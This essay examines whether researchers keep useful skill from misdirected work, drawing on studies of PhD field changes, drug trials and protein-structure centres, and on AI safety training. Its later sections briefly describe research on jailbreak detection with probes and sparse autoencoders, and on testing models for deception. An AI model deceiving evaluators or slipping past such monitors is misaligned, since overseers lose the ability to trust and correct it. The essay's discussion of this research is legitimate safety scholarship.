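Doctoral students are closer to the missing comparison, since they have little research experience and some are also new to their field. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. About 38% of applicants wanted to enter a field other than that of their last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured how far apart the two fields were by comparing the words in each field's published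 abstracts. A move from physics to astronomy scored 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience scored 0.64.

Students who had made an average-sized change of field, about 0.3, took longer to finish. At any given time they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than similar students in the same programme who had not changed field. However, they published about as many papers, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year for citations. A few years of training seem to have been enough for newcomers to catch up in research output.

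Applicants from other fields were less likely to get in, even with equal academic records, so those who did may have had strengths that the data do not record. If so, changing field is a greater disadvantage than it appears. The results are also limited to one university and to students, rather than experienced researchers bringing skills from elsewhere.

The same data include a small test of whether early research experience helps later. Applicants who had taken part in a formal undergraduate research programme were 8.1 percentage points more likely to get an offer, when the average applicant's chance was 15%. Once enrolled, they graduated an estimated 4% more slowly than other students, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Admissions committees evidently value this experience as a sign of ability or commitment, but a summer or two of research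 had no clear effect on the speed of a PhD. It might have improved the work in ways that graduation dates don't reflect.

### Students who leave their mentor's topic

Doctoral students mostly train on somebody else's topic, but they seem to gain more than knowledge of that topic. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, found that the most successful former students worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Students with better mentors were two to four times as likely as similar students to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become star researchers.

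Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) interprets the result as evidence that good mentors pass on more than subject expertise. This is reasonable, and the result is the most encouraging evidence here for a general research skill. But the most talented students may be the most likely both to choose their own topics and to win prizes. Good mentors also attract good students, and their letters of recommendation help those students in any field. A new topic may be close to the mentor's. A student who leaves a mentor's work on one protein to study another has their own topic but can still use nearly everything they learned.

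Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained first as graduate students and then as postdocs, usually under different people. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more than graduate mentors for later success. This could mean that the most recent training is the most useful, as one would expect if skill fades or is tied to a topic, or that postdoctoral mentors have more influence on who gets the next job. The paper's emphasis on intellectual synthesis, or combining what one learned from each mentor, suggests that graduate training is still useful after a move if the researcher can connect it to the new work.

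### General and specific skills

None of these studies measures separate skills, so any division between general and specific ones is partly guesswork. Knowledge of a literature seems to be among the most specific. It includes which results are reliable, which ideas people have already tried and which methods usually go together, and the reference lists that Hill and colleagues studied suggest that newcomers lack some of this knowledge. Contacts and reputation with a particular audience are also specific, although they account for a minority of the penalty for changing topics. How well a hands-on technique carries over probably depends on how widely it is used. For a biologist, knowing how to grow cells in general is useful in more laboratories than knowing how to keep one fussy cell line alive.

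Some skills are likely to carry over better, such as statistics, programming, writing papers, planning a project and noticing early that an experiment has gone wrong. This is consistent with the results of the students who changed field and published as much as their classmates, and of the former apprentices who succeeded on their own topics. The evidence is indirect, since both groups also had help from experts in their new subject.

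It is harder to tell whether research taste carries over to a new topic. If taste rests on learned patterns, as Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition would suggest, those patterns should be much less useful on a topic with different cases. Some parts of taste may apply more widely, such as asking whether any possible result of an experiment would change one's mind. The doctors who trained at the NIH kept a recognisable style of research for decades, which is some evidence that an approach to choosing problems can outlast a particular project.

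How much a researcher keeps from a year spent on the wrong question therefore depends on what they did that year. Suppose two people worked on the same wrong question, one by reading everything written about it and the other by learning to run and analyse large experiments. The second would probably carry more over to the next topic, and the first would keep more only if that topic drew on the same literature.

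## Whether laboratories and whole fields learn by doing

When a researcher leaves a project, some of what they learned may stay behind with colleagues, in a laboratory's routines or in a field's literature. Groups could therefore learn by doing even if experience does little to improve each person's papers. People often conflate the claim that a laboratory gets better at a task it repeats, such as running a clinical trial, with the claim that a field finds new ideas more cheaply as it gains experience. A laboratory's cost per experiment can fall while its field's cost per new idea rises, because the next idea may take many more experiments to find.

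### Skill in biotechnology firms

Jain (2013), in *Learning by Doing and the Locus of Innovative Capability in Biotechnology Research*, looked for a learning curve in the patents of 20,886 scientists at 611 American and Canadian firms between 1970 and 2007. The scientists' own experience mattered most for their productivity, followed by their experience of working together in teams. Contrary to earlier research on learning curves, the firm's accumulated experience had no direct effect. It helped only scientists who knew the relevant subject and had worked together.

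This differs from the car plant, where the learning was in the procedures. If research skill lies mainly in people, a laboratory loses much of what it has learned when they leave, and a new laboratory can acquire a good deal of skill by hiring experienced staff. The result is weaker evidence that practice makes scientists more productive, because someone with many past patents may be an able inventor who would produce more even without learning.

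### Experience in drug trials

Clinical trials are closer to a repeated task. A phase 1 trial tests whether a drug is safe, usually in healthy people. Phases 2 and 3 test whether it works, first in a small group of patients and then in a large one. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, studied about 1,900 compounds that more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. They measured a firm's experience by the number of drugs it had already taken into the same phase, discounted by 10% a year to allow for forgetting. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a drug completes each phase.

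| Trial phase | Firm with one earlier drug in that phase | More experienced firm |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 94% | 90% (15 drugs) |
| Phase 2 | 69% | 81% (25 drugs) |
| Phase 3 | 51% | 81% (30 drugs) |

Experience made little difference in phase 1, where trials are small and simple. Success rates there fell slightly with experience, possibly because experienced firms are stricter about which drugs they take forward. In phase 3, a firm with one earlier drug needs about two attempts for each success, and a firm with 30 needs about 1.2. That is roughly 9% fewer attempts per success with each doubling of experience, less than half the learning rate for airframes.

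Even this estimate may be too high. Large firms have more experience, but also more money and better equipment. When Danzon and colleagues allowed each of the 22 largest firms to have its own fixed level of success, the estimated effects of experience became very imprecise and were no longer statistically significant. Some of these firms may just be good at developing drugs and have grown large for that reason.

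Danzon and colleagues found that experience with the same type of disease made no detectable difference once they accounted for a firm's total experience. The two measures are closely correlated, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But if the finding is right, firms mostly learn how to run trials and deal with regulators, which they can use for almost any drug. Firms may also be able to borrow this skill from partners. Phase 3 drugs that two or more firms developed together were 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than drugs one firm developed alone, although experienced partners may also be good at picking promising drugs.

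### The falling cost of a protein structure

The US Protein Structure Initiative offers a clearer record of costs. To find a protein's three-dimensional shape, researchers usually put its gene into bacteria, purify the protein they make, crystallise it and measure how a crystal scatters X-rays. In 2000, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, began paying research centres to do this on a large scale. The figures below combine data from a *Science* news article, Service (2005), *Structural Genomics, Round 2*, and a progress report by NIGMS (2007).

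| Year of the project | Structures solved | Cost per structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | $670,000 |
| 4 | 350 | $180,000 |
| 5 | about 520 | $138,000 |
| 6 (four large centres only) | about 425 | $94,000 |

Between the first and fourth years, the cost per structure fell by about a third with each doubling of the total number of structures. However, the first year's figure included buying and installing robots. Dividing that year's $31 million budget by 77 structures instead gives about $400,000 per structure, which would make the learning rate about 21%.

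The drop in the sixth year may not be due to learning. The project's first phase had nine centres, but the $94,000 covers only the four that went into large-scale production. According to The Scientist's *Structural bio meeting folds*, the four best centres were already producing structures for $87,000 each in 2005. If these were the same four, the average fell because the project stopped counting the expensive centres.

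Better equipment probably explains most of the fall up to 2005. By then the centres had automated every step, and one was building a robot to run 400,000 crystallization experiments a month. Yet Service reports that the share of targeted genes that led to solved structures had hardly changed, at only 2% to 10%. Just 57% of the cloned genes produced protein, and researchers could purify only 28% of those proteins. The staff seem mainly to have made each attempt cheaper, since a larger share of attempts should have succeeded if they had mostly been learning which proteins to choose and how to handle them.

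Know-how seems to have mattered more later on. In *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues (2010) report that their centre in California went from about 100 structures a year at the end of its first phase to more than 200 midway through the second. They credit improvements at every stage, such as rejecting difficult proteins before starting experiments, testing small samples first and finding ways to rescue failures. Many of these changes came from statistics on thousands of the centre's own attempts, which the team used to replace rules of thumb that had never been properly tested. This is about as clear a case of learning by doing as one could expect in research, though part of the improvement came from money set aside for developing methods, and the account comes from the people who ran the centre.

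Experienced people could also be efficient without a production line. Chandonia and Brenner estimated in *The Impact of Structural Genomics* that Thomas Steitz's laboratory at Yale, which specialised in very large and difficult structures, spent about $166,000 per structure. That was about $14,000 for each different protein chain, less than a quarter of the cost at the best of the centres.

Chandonia and Brenner also compared 104 structures from the centres with 104 from ordinary laboratories. The centres' structures had averaged 11 citations and the others 21, partly because a third of the centres' structures were still unpublished. The centres produced structures more cheaply, but their cost per citation was about the same as other laboratories'. Citations were not the project's aim, and the centres solved about half of the first structures from new protein families. Still, a group's efficiency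 at a task can grow faster than the usefulness of its results to other scientists.

### Cheaper experiments and dearer discoveries

The cost of a discovery is the cost of an experiment multiplied by the number of experiments it takes. Suppose a laboratory's experiments cost $10,000 each and it makes a discovery every 20 experiments, so a discovery costs $200,000. Ten years later, it has learned to run each experiment for $5,000, but the easy questions have been answered and a discovery takes 80 experiments. A discovery now costs $400,000, twice as much as before, but it would cost $800,000 if the laboratory had not learned to run experiments more cheaply.

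With a learning rate of 20%, the cost per experiment falls by 20% each time a laboratory's total number of experiments doubles. Discoveries become more expensive only if the number of experiments per discovery rises by more than 25% over the same doubling (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). At exactly 25%, the cost per discovery stays flat even though the laboratory is learning, and the falling cost per experiment doesn't show that each discovery now takes more experiments.

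The drug trials show some sign of both trends. A firm with more experience of its own was more likely to succeed in phase 3, but the chance of success was about two percentage points lower for every 100 drugs that the industry had already tested against the same type of disease. Danzon and colleagues suggest that firms in crowded areas have to pursue riskier targets, or that regulators expect more of a new drug when patients already have several others. But in phase 1, the industry's experience slightly raised the chance of success, perhaps because firms learned about safety from one another.

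### Whether past discoveries help or hinder

Economists describe a field's progress with an idea production function:

ΔA = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, ΔA is the amount researchers add to it in a year, S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, because researchers have better theories and tools, and negative if they make new ones harder, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

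Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises unless φ is at least 1. So past discoveries can help researchers add more knowledge each year and still make it harder to sustain the same growth rate. If φ is 0.5 and the stock of knowledge quadruples, the same researchers add twice as much each year, but the growth rate halves.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimate from research spending. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. An essay in the magazine Asterisk summarises their other cases. Crop yields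 in the United States grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown more slowly.

These numbers give a rough estimate of φ. For growth to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of researchers must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8 for chips and between −2 and −4 for crops. The two fields therefore have very different values of φ, although Bloom and colleagues' measure falls in both.

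Past discoveries greatly helped chip researchers. Density rose roughly three-million-fold over the period, and the number of transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of more than 100,000. Keeping up the pace of doubling still took more researchers, because each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before. Crop researchers had no such help, and the yearly gain in yield per researcher fell by between 70% and 92%. If researchers duplicated some of each other's work, both estimates of φ would be higher.

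Neither case shows whether the researchers were learning. Bloom and colleagues measured something like the cost per discovery in the example above, which depends on both how much researchers had learned and how hard the remaining problems were.

### The burden of knowledge

A field may slow down because newcomers have more to learn, as well as because easy ideas run short. The economist Benjamin Jones, who was not part of Bloom's team, calls this the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to master what earlier ones found before it can add anything, whereas new factory workers can follow procedures they don't fully understand. Jones argued that education must therefore keep getting longer as knowledge accumulates, as Shkliarevsky (2022) explains in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*. Newcomers can limit this by specialising, but they then know less of the subject and need larger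 teams to cover the rest. The pivot penalty has steepened over the past five decades, which is consistent with a growing burden of knowledge.

Conti and Liu (2013), in *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, looked for this burden in the records of the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They followed 991 graduate students and 2,427 postdocs between 1970 and 2000. Graduate training lengthened from about five years to six, and postdoctoral work from three to four. Later trainees took longer to publish their first paper and wrote fewer first-author papers, but had more co-authors, mostly from outside their own laboratory.

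Jones's argument would predict this, but Conti and Liu point out that a shortage of permanent jobs could also keep people in training for longer. Journals had also become more selective, which would delay first papers regardless of how much trainees knew. Some of the differences were no longer statistically significant after Conti and Liu controlled for the year of enrolment, and MIT is far from typical.

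Longer training also cannot explain much of the decline on its own. If a career lasts 40 years from the start of graduate school, lengthening training from eight years to ten cuts the years of independent research from 32 to 30, a loss of about 6%. Bloom and colleagues, whom Shkliarevsky quotes, estimate that research productivity in the American economy halves every 13 years. If the burden of knowledge is a main cause of that decline, it must lower productivity mostly through narrower expertise and the effort of coordinating larger teams.

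### Whether the decline is real

Some critics think the decline in research productivity comes from how it is measured. According to Shkliarevsky, the writer Alexey Guzey objects to Bloom and colleagues' use of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. Guzey argues that it measures innovation poorly, that a handful of industries cannot represent all research, and that nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling.

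Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to measure ideas more directly by counting patents. They linked 45 years of patents to the research spending and growth of American firms. Patents per unit of research input had risen, and they found no systematic decline in patenting after accounting for firms' research spending. Firms that patented more still grew faster, but the growth that patents did not account for had declined. On this evidence, firms produce ideas as well as they ever did, and something else is holding back their growth.

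Asterisk's essay, which draws on a 2025 version of the study, blames markets that no longer reward the most productive firms as well as they used to. It also reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure of the increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

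Patent counts have much the same weakness as paper counts, because a firm can file more patents without having more ideas. The breakthrough measure partly corrects for this. But a patent in a fast-growing area such as software will resemble many later ones partly because so many people entered that area. The stock market value of the average patent has also fallen. This could mean that markets reward good ideas less, as Asterisk argues, or that the ideas are smaller.

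The market explanation is plausible for crops, since farmers may not buy better seeds even when researchers produce them. It is much less plausible for chips, where density is an engineering measure and manufacturers put the improvements into products. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, compares Bloom and colleagues' results with other studies and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder. Steady percentage improvements in a given technology probably do get harder, but this doesn't establish that the number of new ideas per researcher has fallen across the economy.

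### What AI could change

Fort and colleagues' records cover 45 years from the 1970s and end before AI systems did much research, so they can't show whether AI has made ideas easier to find. But the dispute affects how much one should expect from AI. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation in Washington, points out that if falling research productivity is the main problem, a large supply of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs, but if the problem is in markets, more ideas alone will not solve it.

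The effect of research effort also depends on φ. In the idea production function, a permanent tenfold increase in effort would eventually raise knowledge to 10^(λ/(1−φ)) times the level it would otherwise have reached. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, as for the crop with the slowest growth in research, that is only about 2.2 times. With φ at 0.8, as for chips, it is 100,000 times, although physical limits would presumably stop progress long before that.

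AI can also replace a repeated task instead of making it cheaper. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, report that structures from the large centres helped train software that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and that these predictions had improved enormously. For many proteins, scientists may now be able to skip much of the process that the centres spent more than a decade refining. The staff's experience of growing crystals is therefore less useful, though their data proved very valuable.

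### What to expect in a young field

A field usually makes its easiest discoveries while it is young. Arbesman (2011), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, used size as a rough measure of how hard something was to find. The average diameter of newly discovered asteroids halved about every 28 years, and the average weight of newly discovered mammals about every 27. People still discovered about 250 new mammals a decade, and asteroids at an increasing rate, because effort and instruments improved. The mammal figures fit a smooth curve poorly, and since most mammals are small, the average would tend to fall anyway once people had found the big ones. Even so, people generally find the most conspicuous things first.

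Newcomers to a young field also have less to read, so they can reach its frontier in months instead of years. If the field has repeated tasks, practice should cut their cost quickly, because the first doublings of experience take little work.

Learning by doing can be difficult in a young field, which may not yet have any task worth repeating. The protein centres knew from the start what a solved structure was, but still took several years to reach full speed. People who are still working out what to measure may run ten different kinds of experiment and gain little experience of any of them. They may also become efficient at an experiment that the field later abandons.

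To tell growing skill from easy problems, a young field can choose a few tasks it expects to repeat, such as reproducing a standard result, and record how long they take each year. Jain's results also suggest that a small field should worry about losing people, since much of what it has learned may be held by a few dozen researchers.

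## Whether early AI safety work pays off as training even when misdirected

Early AI safety researchers had to guess what powerful AI systems would be like, and how they would go wrong, before anyone had built them. Years spent on a bad guess may still have trained people who now work on better problems. Nobody seems to have tracked AI safety researchers the way others have tracked physicists and biologists, so the evidence comes from arguments, surveys and individual careers.

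### Ord's argument about timing

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes is worth the most. His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. In his example, someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers might also do the same work faster with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

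Other effects favour starting early. Correcting a movement that is heading the wrong way helps more the sooner it happens, an effect Ord calls course setting. Early money and effort can also grow. Money that earns a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour two or three decades later, and Ord guessed that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also requires a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, so adding many researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last effect, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years at most is enough.

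Self-improvement is the effect that matters most for misdirected work. A person who learns a skill at 25 has longer to use it than one who learns it at 45. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. A researcher who spends half a day of each five-day week keeping a skill current loses 10% of their time, so the skill has to raise output in the remaining time by more than 11% to be worth keeping. Knowing how to design a fair comparison probably meets Ord's condition, but detailed knowledge of one generation of AI models probably doesn't.

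Ord recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility or help recruit people. His examples of self-improvement include education and better time management, and he doesn't estimate how much people learn from doing research on the wrong problem.

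The one-tenth figure is a guess, and it compares the same work at two dates. A 25-year-old in 2014 could not move that year of work to 2026, but could only use it to build something that lasts, such as skill, money or more people in the field. So the useful comparison is between a year of research that will probably be misdirected and a year of study, paid work or recruiting.

Ord also assumed there was plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Those dates now look late, as AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, and some people in AI safety plan for systems that outperform the best human experts by about 2028. If they are right, research in 2014 was about 14 years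 early instead of 26 or more, so it was less premature than Ord thought. But people who start now have much less time to use what they learn.

### Early work as an investment

A newcomer who spends six months on a poor idea still has to read, write code, run experiments and defend the results. Scientists in other fields seem to learn the most when they are new to the work, and in AI safety's early years nearly everyone was.

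People in AI safety have argued over whether a physics PhD student who wanted to enter the field should join MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The student feared ending up with a pointless project. Supporters of the programme replied that even a useless project would teach the student a lot about one area and a little about a dozen others, and introduce them to plenty of people to argue with about what matters. The student could then drop the project. An opponent thought the student would do better with $30,000 a year and time to think from scratch, because the project would use up their motivation and surround them with people doing the same kind of work, with a grant application due soon afterwards.

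Both sides accepted that the student would learn something, but they disagreed about whether the student would later be free to use it on a better problem.

Another argument for early work is that people often can't tell at the time which work is misdirected. When OpenAI's GPT-2, an early text generator, wrote a story about unicorns in 2019, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this was a step towards general AI or an amusing dead end. Some papers that now look crucial to the history of language models attracted little notice at first. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, may be in the same position now. Newcomers therefore can't just choose to train on the right problem, and it is fairer to compare a misdirected project with others that looked reasonable at the time.

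### Whether the field trains people on easy problems

Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think most of their field has drifted to easy problems instead of important ones. They compare the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The critics explain the drift mainly by selection. Suppose 100 newcomers join the field. Half try to solve a hard problem, such as getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its sensors are misleading, and half work on an easier one. After six months, five of the first group and 40 of the second have results, and funders renew only those 45 grants. Now 89% of the remaining researchers work on the easier problem, though the funders never meant to favour it. The critics also think that newcomers turn away from the hard problem when they see no way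 to begin, go back to something manageable, and later find reasons for having done so.

If this is right, the field's most experienced people have worked mostly on easy problems. The critics don't expect practice to fix this. They have tried to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of earlier technical study, roughly to the level of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. Skill would then come mainly from separate training rather than learning by doing.

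Other researchers reply, with good reason, that many recruits already have a technical background. Only about a fifth of recent MATS participants were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals, so if the field is still stuck on easy problems, a lack of technical skill is probably not the main reason. They also note that solving a simplified version of a problem is a standard way to make progress on the full one, and that people can make the opposite mistake of staying too long on a hard problem without making progress. By one rough recollection, decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, once took up about 30% of the field's research time, and critics of that work think the field waited too long to experiment on real models.

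The most important argument for the training value of early work is that nearly all newcomers contribute little at first, and some become useful with experience. In a field that doubles in size every two years, at least half of the members always have less than two years' experience. Beginners would therefore do a large share of the work at any time, even if everyone were improving. Finding out whether people move on to harder problems would require following the same researchers for several years.

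A misdirected year can also teach bad habits. Junior researchers need papers and grants, so they learn to choose projects that will produce something presentable within months. Some found they learned more after they stopped choosing projects this way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system for training, funding and publishing outside universities, which lets young researchers keep up with the latest models. They get feedback faster than they would from a journal, but much of it presumably comes from people who share their assumptions.

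### Skill that speeds up AI development

People can also use the skills they learn in safety research to make AI more capable, which many in AI safety think adds to the danger. Training on a misdirected safety project could then do more harm than good.

Figures from the MATS programme suggest that a minority of its participants go on to work on AI capabilities. In a survey of former participants, as reported by Longterm Wiki, 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities and 29% were doing alignment research independently. In a later count, eight alumni had safety jobs for each one who had a capabilities job.

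Defenders of such programmes also point out that safety is the smaller field, so each extra person makes more difference there. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This would not help if dangerous AI arrived much sooner as a result, but here the change is small. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, dangerous AI arrives in about nine and a half years instead of ten, and the safety field puts in about 14,300 researcher-years before then instead of 10,000.

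The example treats all researchers alike, but a few people can matter much more than the rest. Some people think early efforts to interest others in AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could make the total effect of those efforts negative. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) accepts that recruiting and training people can do harm but thinks the benefits have probably been much larger. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of these programmes, and so is well informed but has a stake in the question.

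### Which safety work gives clear feedback

Some kinds of safety work give researchers the regular, prompt feedback they need to learn from experience, while others give hardly any.

| Kind of work | When the researcher finds out if it worked | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Building a detector for harmful requests | Days or weeks, by testing it on new requests | Whether it will work on later models |
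| Improving an interpretability tool's score on a standard measure | Hours or days | Whether the tool is useful for anything |
| Testing a model for deceptive behaviour | Weeks | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Proving a theorem about an idealised agent | Weeks or months, by checking the proof | Whether real systems resemble the agent |
| Choosing which problem to work on | Years, if ever | Whether another choice would have been better |

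The last row is the most worrying. Kidd, a director of MATS, points out that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that the observable proxies may be highly misleading. AI safety researchers therefore have little reliable feedback from which to develop research taste.

Easy problems tend to give quick feedback. A newcomer may therefore learn more technique from building a detector for harmful requests than from working on a deep question without making progress, even if the deep question matters more. The drift toward easy problems that critics complain about could improve newcomers' technique but worsen their judgment about which problems are worth working on. Starting with a short, easy project might avoid this problem, as long as the newcomer then actually changes topic.

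Quick feedback can also be the wrong feedback, as work on one interpretability method shows.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

An AI model usually spreads each concept over many of its internal units, which makes the units hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could recognise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once made scaling these autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals.

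Researchers often judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of active features. They could calculate this score as soon as training finished, so they could make steady, visible progress. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warned that the score may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Someone who spent a year improving the score would have had clear, frequent feedback on something that perhaps didn't matter much.

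In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious goals later, they should already be useful for something now. They chose the task of detecting when a user wants to do harm, including when the request uses a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

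The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder apparently discarded information that the task required.

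Other groups had found similar weaknesses in other uses of the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on that paper, so the two results are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, though they did not call it useless.

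The team learned from the work that linear probes are effective and take little compute, and suggested using them to monitor the most advanced models for unsafe behaviour. They also kept autoencoders as a tool for finding faults in datasets. The autoencoders' features had revealed differences in formatting, such as brackets at the end of prompts, that a classifier could have used as a shortcut. This gain is smaller than it seems, because Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the same faults by other means, given more time.

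The most transferable lesson was probably how to judge a research programme. The team picked a task that other people cared about, measured success without reference to interpretability, and compared the new method with a good simple one. A researcher can do the same with almost any method, so this research taste could remain useful after people stop using autoencoders.

The team planned to move to neighbouring subjects, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. All of these still involve examining a model's internals. Like the researchers who had relied on a retracted paper, the team was making a small change of direction and could probably keep using most of its technical skill.

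The case is good evidence that experienced people can keep something useful from a disappointing line of work, but weaker evidence that the work was necessary. Comparing a new method with a simple one is ordinary practice in machine learning, and the team might have learned to insist on it sooner if they had started with a practical task. The lesson may also be partly wrong. One critic argued that there was little reason to expect any interpretability method to help with tasks like these, so the failure was a poor test of autoencoders in particular.

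The account by Smith and colleagues is also subject to survivorship bias. They had jobs at a company that could pay them to change direction, and enough standing to publish a negative result without much risk. A student who spent two years on autoencoders, found no job and left the field would probably not have written a progress report about it.

### From theory to experiments

Much early safety work was theoretical, so one way to test its value as training is to see whether theorists later did good experimental work. Few such cases are documented. Gabriel Wu's is the closest among the career stories that Bergal collected. As a student at Harvard, Wu joined weekly discussions of existential risk, attended a bootcamp on interpretability and interned at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. He then led the university's AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center, which focuses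 on theory. He now works on alignment at OpenAI.

Wu's career shows that a period of theoretical work need not prevent someone from later joining a company that trains large models. It doesn't show that theory prepared him for experiments, because he had practical training before he worked with the theorists. His contacts and his knowledge of the field may have helped him as much as any technique.

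The other stories are similar. Marius Hobbhahn studied machine learning to work on AI safety and joined MATS in 2023. He concluded that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so. Ryan Kidd modelled nuclear winter before he turned to AI. He then did a research project at MATS and sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, which he has helped to lead since late 2022. He seems to have learned at least as much about training researchers from his project as about its subject.

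Bergal asked people who seemed to be doing high-impact work how they had got there, so this sample also leaves out those who did not end up in such work. Suppose 15 of every 100 able newcomers end up in high-impact jobs whatever they work on first. If 100 newcomers began with theory, the 15 who got such jobs could truthfully describe how they went from theory to a good job, although the theory had made no difference. Their stories would look the same if theory had helped a great deal.

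### How quickly newcomers become useful

Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed the four most important influences on their career. Sixty percent named at least one organisation or programme that Bergal's team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%) and conferences on effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible (12%).

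These figures support Ord's argument for early growth, since deliberate recruiting seems to have changed what many people work on. They provide little evidence about skill. Six respondents named MATS and seven named one of Redwood's technical bootcamps, about 2% each, but both programmes were only a year or two old. The survey also left out people who encountered the same influences but went into other work, and the funder was partly assessing its own grants.

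One commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who started in AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. On that view, funders should already be spending less on beginners. Bergal replied that many people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruiting and training is worthwhile even if little time remains. Another commenter thought this objection was misplaced because people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, not through research.

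Bergal's reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for early misdirected work. If newcomers become useful within a year, someone who spent five years on the wrong problem is only about a year ahead of someone who did something else and joined once the right problem was clear. Fast learning is a reason to recruit now, but it also suggests there was little need to worry about starting in 2014.

How fast people learn probably depends on the job. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a report on what employers in the field want, distinguishes "iterators", who make progress within an established approach, from "connectors", who link theory with experiments. Iterators can develop through technical experience and training on the job, while connectors need long periods of study, debate and immersion in the subject. A decade of early, partly misdirected thinking is therefore most likely to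 have been useful training for connectors. But the field gives its least reliable feedback on their main skill, conceptual judgement, so some of them will have spent the decade becoming confident in mistaken ideas.

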